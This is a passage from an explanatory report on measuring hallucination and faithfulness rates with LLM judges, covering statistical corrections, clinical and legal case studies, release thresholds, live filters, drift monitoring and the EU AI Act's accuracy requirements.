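High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, as the earlier example of two chatbots showed. Dorner and colleagues calculated that a judge with 95 per cent agreement could reverse the order of two systems up to 10 points apart if its mistakes all raised one system's score and lowered the other's. Real judges are unlikely to be that bad. But when Llama 3 70B's answers were used as the answer key for MMLU, the ranking of the top ten models changed considerably, even though 79 per cent of those answers were right. Better models were marked wrong when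 they correctly answered questions that Llama had got wrong.

### Choosing which answers people read

The limit applies when people label a simple random sample. A judge can save more if it also helps to choose the sample.

In the running example, about 14 per cent of the flagged answers are unsupported, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 58 flagged answers. Suppose people instead label 315 flagged answers and 685 unflagged ones, and the developer weights the two groups by their true shares:

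rate = 0.0575 × (share unsupported among flagged) + 0.9425 × (share unsupported among unflagged)

This estimate is still unbiased, and its standard error is about 0.20 points, compared with 0.31 for a random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 2,500 labels to reach that precision, so this method uses 60 per cent fewer labels instead of 10 per cent fewer. However, labellers would on average find only one or two errors among the 685 unflagged answers, and each one would raise the estimate by about 0.14 points, so the developer would need a confidence interval designed for very small counts.

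Translation researchers had tried a similar combination before prediction-powered inference was named. In *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022) used documents and automatic metrics to choose which passages people should rate. They then used the metric scores again to adjust the estimate. Their average error was up to 20 per cent lower than with random sampling. Because error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a random sample would need about 56 per cent more ratings to match their best result.

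### Labels from the system in use

Both corrections can be badly wrong if the labelled answers differ from the ones the developer wants to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction will be off if developers measure a judge's error rates on a convenient test set that is easier than the material in use. Suppose the judge's specificity was 95 per cent on the test set but is 94 per cent on the chatbot's real answers. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the judge will flag 6.7 per cent of the answers, and the corrected estimate will be 2.3 per cent.

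The two methods also differ in whether a developer can reuse old labels after changing the system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that the Rogan–Gladen correction can in principle carry over to another model if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That assumption is risky because judges can miss most of one system's errors and catch most of another's, as happened with Nemotron and T5.

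Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption, but it does need new labels. Suppose an old chatbot gave unsupported answers 10 per cent of the time. The example judge would have flagged 12.5 per cent of all its answers, 2.5 points too many. The developer releases a new version with a true rate of 1 per cent, and the judge flags 5.75 per cent of its answers. Subtracting the old 2.5 points gives 3.25 per cent, more than three times the true rate, even though the judge hasn't changed. False alarms now make up a larger share of the flags, and the developer can detect this only with labels on the new version's answers.

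New labels are also needed when the users or the documents change. For instance, a hospital that starts using its note-taking tool in a children's ward should have clinicians label a sample of notes from that ward. Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels, and some of those labels will be open to dispute.

### Answers based on retrieved passages

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2023) applied prediction-powered inference to retrieval-augmented generation. A language model first writes questions and answers from the developer's own documents, including deliberately wrong answers. ARES then trains three small judges on this material, one to check whether the retrieved passage is relevant to the question, one to check whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and one to check whether the answer addresses the question. It combines the judges' labels with at least 150 human labels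 to produce an estimate and a confidence interval for each system.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the faithfulness estimates on two sets of answers that people had labelled, using 200 of the human labels each time:

| Answers | Judge's accuracy | Estimated share faithful | True share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations based on Wikipedia | 62.5% | 47.8% | 45.8% |
| News summaries | 84.0% | 83.5% | 85.9% |

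Both estimates were within 2.5 points of the truth, even though the judge was wrong on more than a third of the Wikipedia answers. But estimates from 200 human labels alone would have had standard errors of about 3.5 and 2.5 points, so these two results can't show that the judge improved the estimates.

ARES is known for needing 78 per cent fewer human labels than ordinary evaluation, but that figure comes from tests of relevance, not faithfulness. The tests used nine mock systems, built by mixing right and wrong passages or answers in different proportions. ARES used one set of 300 human labels for all nine, while the comparison method used 150 for each, or 1,350 in total. Much of the saving therefore came from sharing labels between systems. Sharing was fairly safe here because the mock systems drew their right and wrong examples from the same sources. Real chatbots make different kinds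 of mistakes, so a developer who shares labels between them is assuming that the judge's errors on one chatbot carry over to the others.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ranked real combinations of search methods and language models. Their rankings had an average Kendall's τ with the correct ranking of 0.91 for passage relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, but they were 6 to 7 points wide, so they would often overlap for systems close in quality.

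The judges still worked after moderate changes in the type of question or document, and the human labels made up for some of the accuracy they lost. The judges failed when the changes were larger. Kendall's τ was only 0.33 when judges trained on English questions assessed other languages, and 0.28 when they assessed computer code. Today's general-purpose judges would probably handle both changes better than these small models did, but a developer would still need human labels from the new setting to check.

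## When a faithfulness score can support a safety decision

The number and kind of human labels a developer needs depend on the decision the score will support. A judge may be good enough for choosing between two versions of a prompt but far too unreliable for keeping invented allergies out of patient records. The table covers five common uses.

| Use | Costlier mistake | Evidence needed | Does it usually exist? |
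|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between versions | Discarding a better version | Agreement with people on pairs of similar versions | For translation, but seldom for faithfulness |
| Setting a limit for release | Releasing a system above the limit | Human labels on a random sample of that system's answers | Rarely enough of them |
| Blocking single answers | Letting a harmful claim through | Sensitivity and specificity at the chosen cutoff, on local answers | Sometimes, but mostly from other material |
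| Watching for drift | Missing a real rise in errors | An unchanged judge and fresh human labels at intervals | Seldom |
| Publishing a rate | Understating the rate | A human-checked random sample and a clear definition of an error | Occasionally, often from outsiders |

### Choosing between development versions

A developer who tests a new version every week can tolerate some wrong choices, because later comparisons may correct them. Discarding a better version is a more serious mistake, because nobody is likely to look at it again. Microsoft probably discarded good translation systems by preselecting versions with BLEU, although Kocmi and colleagues call their evidence for this indirect.

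The judge has to agree with people on versions about as similar as the ones the developer is comparing, and on the same kind of text. In the Microsoft data, on pairs of systems that people could tell apart, BLEU scored the better system higher 88.2 per cent of the time overall but only 61.5 per cent on parliamentary discussions. COMET dropped much less, from 96.5 to 93.6 per cent. The parliamentary figures cover only 78 pairs, but a developer who had tested BLEU mainly on news would have had little reason to expect the drop.

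When a change has a large effect, people can often detect it without an automated judge. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each producing 25 AI-written notes of primary care consultations. Two clinicians read every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

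In one experiment, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The notes were much worse than those from an earlier version with a structured prompt. Major hallucinations, meaning unsupported statements that could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, rose from 4 to 25, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. A sample of 25 notes was large enough to reject that workflow, but too small to confirm a smaller gain from another prompt, which reduced major hallucinations from 4 to 1.

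A judge is more useful for the many small changes to a model that people don't have time to compare. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six open-weight judges with clinical experts on German hospital texts. They accept that a biased judge may still rank versions of a model consistently under fixed conditions, but say developers must report the bias alongside the score.

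The bias matters more when a person wrote one of the texts. In comparisons between discharge summaries written by people and by a model, the experts chose the human-written one 84.6 per cent of the time, and the judge in the paper's case study chose it 66.3 per cent of the time. Replacing the experts with that judge changed the winner in 41.7 per cent of comparisons.

### Setting a limit for release

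Suppose a hospital will release a note-taking tool only if fewer than one note in 1,000 contains an unsupported claim. An unsafe release could harm patients, which is worse than a delay, so the hospital needs an upper limit on the true share of notes with unsupported claims. Showing that the tool beats its rivals doesn't provide that limit.

The simplest test is to have people check a random sample of notes and require that they find no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* notes contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. To have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the hospital needs a sample large enough for this chance to be at most 5 per cent:

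(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of 0.1 per cent, this gives 2,995 notes, or about 3,000. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,740.

A good tool can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05 per cent, half the limit, the chance of finding no failures in 3,000 notes is only 22 per cent. Even with a true rate of 0.01 per cent, it would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A hospital that doesn't want to reject good tools needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few failures.

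The calculation also holds only if the people checking the notes notice every unsupported claim. If they miss one in three faulty notes, a clean sample of 3,000 shows only that the true rate is below 0.15 per cent.

Clinical studies seldom come close to this. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences from 450 AI-written clinical notes, which they believe is the largest manual evaluation of such notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47 per cent, and classed 84 of them as major. But a hospital releases whole notes, and these averaged 29 sentences. If the hallucinations were spread independently, about 35 per cent of the notes would contain at least one and 17 per cent would contain a major one. They probably cluster in some notes, which would make the true shares lower.

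The 450 notes also came from 18 experiments, including the one with the failed workflow. Asgari and colleagues report that refining the prompts brought major errors below the rates previously reported for human note-takers. Their improved prompt produced one major hallucination in 25 notes, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 18 per cent.

Other studies often lack even this much evidence. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies. Only two had tested a model on data from an institution or population not used in its development, and only one had analysed the risks to patients.

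### Using a judge to find failures

A judge can help people find failures much faster than reading at random. Suppose 10 of 10,000 notes contain an unsupported claim, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. It flags eight of the faulty notes and about 500 sound ones. A person would find one failure in about every 63 flagged notes on average, compared with one in every 1,000 notes read at random. This is a good way to find out what goes wrong and fix it before release.

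But if people read all the flagged notes and find nothing, the tool may still be unsafe. Its errors may simply be of a kind that the judge misses, like nearly all of Nemotron's plausible additions. To estimate the overall rate, the hospital must also sample the unflagged notes and weight the results, as before. In general, if people read note *i* with probability *qᵢ*, each failure they find counts as 1/qᵢ failures, and the estimate for *N* notes is

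rate = (1 / N) × Σ 1/qᵢ

where the sum covers only the failures they find. Suppose people read every flagged note and a random tenth of the others. A failure among the flagged notes counts once, and a failure among the others counts ten times. If they find eight failures among the flagged notes and none among the others, the estimate is 8 in 10,000, or 0.08 per cent.

That is below the hospital's limit, but the true rate may not be. If 28 faulty notes were hidden among the unflagged ones, the chance that a random tenth would include none of them is 0.9²⁸, or about 5 per cent. So the true number could plausibly be as high as 36 in 10,000. To show that the tool's rate of unflagged failures is below 0.1 per cent, people would again have to read about 3,000 unflagged notes without finding a faulty one.

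If staff instead read whatever looks suspicious, nobody knows each note's probability of being read, so the weights can't be calculated. Some notes may have had no chance of being read, and weighting the others can't correct for their absence.

### Blocking single answers

A live filter has to decide about each answer before anyone sees it. Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's answers are unsupported, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. For 10,000 answers, the results are:

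| | Blocked | Shown to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The filter lowers the share of unsupported answers that users see from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But it also withholds one answer in 17, and six out of seven of those are sound.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the two mistakes are. The filter does more good than harm if showing an unsupported answer is worse than withholding a sound one by a factor of more than

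(1 − specificity) × (1 − p) / (sensitivity × p)

which is 495/80, or about 6, in the example. An invented drug dose is surely more than six times as bad as a message that tells the user to ask a pharmacist. A slightly wrong date in a museum guide probably isn't. If only 0.1 per cent of the answers were unsupported, the factor would be about 62, so the same filter becomes harder to justify as the chatbot improves.

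A hospital can make this calculation only if it knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff it will use. Pakull and colleagues tested how well judges detected errors in letters to cancer patients. With the same detailed prompt, one general-purpose Qwen model caught 90 per cent of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, while medgemma-27b-it, a model adapted for medicine, caught 13 per cent. A hospital that chose the medical model because it sounded more suitable would have had a judge that missed most of these errors.

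Even the best judge missed 10 per cent of these errors (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18 per cent), and it raised many false alarms. A version of the same Qwen model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms, but with this prompt it caught only 62 per cent of the errors. Pakull and colleagues accept judges for choosing which texts clinicians review, but not as unsupervised filters. They tested only open-weight models, because European data protection law restricts sending patient records to outside servers, and the best closed models might do better.

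Judges have also done well on a narrower task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) compared a judge with physicians on AI answers to real patients' questions about surgery. The two agreed on 93.1 per cent of answers, with a Cohen's κ of 0.852, and the judge's overall assessment was not systematically more or less favourable than the physicians'. This is encouraging for estimating how well such a chatbot performs, but a hospital that wanted to use the judge as a filter would still need to know what share of the seriously wrong answers it caught.

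A developer who has the chatbot rewrite a blocked answer until it passes is optimising the answer for the score, so a pass is then weaker evidence that the answer is faithful.

### Watching for drift

After release, a developer can use the judge to monitor whether answers are getting worse because of *drift*, a gradual change in a system's performance. Drift can happen, for example, when users ask different questions or the company behind the system's model updates it. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, which tested a panel of judges against physicians on clinical summaries, proposes using such panels for continuous safety monitoring.

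This requires the judge's own error rates to stay the same, but its flag rate doesn't have to match the true rate of unsupported answers. In the example, the judge flags 5.75 per cent of answers when 1 per cent are unsupported. If the true rate doubles to 2 per cent, the flag rate will rise to 6.5 per cent. With 10,000 answers a week, chance alone usually moves the weekly flag rate by only about 0.2 points, so the developer would probably notice the rise within a week or two.

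However, the flag rate would rise by almost the same amount if the judge's specificity fell from 95 to 94.2 per cent, perhaps because the chatbot had started to write longer answers. The more dangerous case is a change that leaves the flag rate where it was. Suppose an update to the chatbot doubles the true rate but also makes the errors subtler, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 80 to 40 per cent. It would then flag

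0.40 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 5.7%

of answers, which is almost exactly what it flagged before.

The developer can partly address this problem by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old answers every week. Any change in those scores comes from the judge, not the chatbot. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing each verdict in the hospital's record system with the judge's name, prompt, random seed and time, so that staff can investigate later. The seed matters because when the researchers repeated the error-detection test with different seeds, the judges' verdicts on the same text differed 6.5 to 10.3 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

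Rescoring old answers can't detect a new kind of error that the judge misses, so the developer also needs new human labels at regular intervals, including for answers the judge didn't flag. Published clinical research provides little evidence of how reliable judges remain over months of use. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review of 11 studies, found none that had followed a system in clinical use.

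### Publishing a rate

People may check a system's answers less carefully if its published error rate is low, so understating the rate does more harm than overstating it. For example, in February 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's AI research tool.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that tool and two others by hand. They wrote more than 200 legal queries, registered them publicly before the test, and ran them between March and May 2024. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if it failed to address the query or gave correct information without citing a source.

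| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | about 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | about 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates across all queries, but Ask Practical Law AI often gave no complete answer. Among complete answers, its hallucination rate is nearly one half, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A vendor could therefore choose the denominator that makes its product look better.

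Magesh and colleagues rejected having AI tools check themselves, because checking requires careful attention to legal authority. A fourth person who hadn't seen the original labels relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with 85.4 per cent of the labels (κ of 0.77). The researchers had included difficult queries, such as those with false premises or about overruled cases, so the results don't measure how often lawyers get hallucinated answers in ordinary work. The products have also changed. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it appears to have tested older versions.

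Even a faithfulness judge that made no mistakes would find some of the errors hard to detect. Lexis+ AI answered one question with the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from the 1992 case *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. An answer that reports *Casey* correctly is faithful to that case but wrong about current law. In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land. The case it cited describes that law, but the court held the law unconstitutional. A faithfulness judge that checks one sentence at a time could easily pass the description. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a legal tool gives correct answers.

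AI companies have also used judges to measure the error rates in *system cards*, the reports on safety and performance that they publish with new models. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI used a judge with web access to check the truth, rather than the faithfulness, of factual claims in answers to typical ChatGPT requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version made 65 per cent fewer errors per claim than o3, an earlier model.

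People who checked the judge's verdicts agreed with 75 per cent of them, and OpenAI said that in the disputed cases the judge tended to find real errors that people had missed. A difference as large as 65 per cent is decent evidence that the newer model was more accurate, because the judge would have to treat the two models very differently to produce all of it. An absolute rate needs more support, because we can't tell from 75 per cent agreement how many errors the judge missed or how many false alarms it raised.

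Published rates are also hard to compare. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, reported hallucination rates in medical summarisation range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Some of that range must reflect different models and tasks, but the rates also depend on the definition of an error and the unit of counting, as the sentence and note rates from Asgari and colleagues illustrate. A useful report would state the definition and the unit, describe how the developer chose the answers, and give a confidence interval. If a judge supplied most of the labels, the developer should use a random sample of human labels to correct the rate.

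### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require systems the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't name a metric or set a minimum score. An explanatory passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* urges developers to present the information clearly and without misleading statements. A note-taking tool's instructions might say "faithfulness: 98 per cent". That could mean that a judge accepted 98 per cent of the claims, or that clinicians found no unsupported claim in 98 per cent of the notes. A hospital would need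 to know which, and a developer who gave only the number would arguably mislead the hospital.

These duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act
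- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, which include the EU's rules on medical devices

According to the amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. A system on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how developers should monitor high-risk systems after release, and that guidance could cover drift.

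Many tools that use faithfulness scores will never fall under Article 15. A note-taking tool would be high-risk under Annex I only if it counted as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, and needed an outside assessment. Annex III covers legal research by or for courts, but not a law firm's ordinary research. Customers of tools that Article 15 doesn't cover will have to ask for the evidence themselves.

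### The case for using imperfect scores

Requiring good evidence for a judge before anyone uses it could leave many systems unchecked. Only two of the 11 studies in the Alzheimer's review measured how often the models hallucinated. Human review is a slow alternative. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, describes a study in which physicians took about 10 minutes to rate a clinical summary and a judge took 22 seconds. Checking 3,000 summaries would therefore take physicians about 500 hours and the judge about 18. The judge's ratings agreed well with the physicians', with an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is complete agreement.

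People also make errors when they write notes and check AI drafts. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that a clinical note written by a person contains at least one error and four omissions on average. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which primary care physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts with errors.

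A judge's verdict can make people less careful, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions and included far more wrong ones than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't apply directly to practice. But a physician may well read a draft less closely after seeing that a judge marked it as supported.

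A filter can reduce the number of faulty drafts that reach patients even if physicians read less carefully because they trust it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts contain an unsupported claim, and physicians catch and correct a third of those 100. Without a filter, 67 faulty drafts reach patients. If the filter blocks 80 of the 100 and physicians read the rest just as carefully, about 13 reach patients. If physicians trust the filter and stop reading, 20 do, which is still far fewer than 67.

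A weaker filter could make things worse. If it caught only 27 of the 100 faulty drafts, about the share that the Vectara detector caught on RAGTruth, and the physicians stopped reading the drafts, 73 would reach patients. A filter that replaces human reading reduces errors only if it catches more of them than the readers did, so a hospital has to measure how many errors its readers and the filter each catch.
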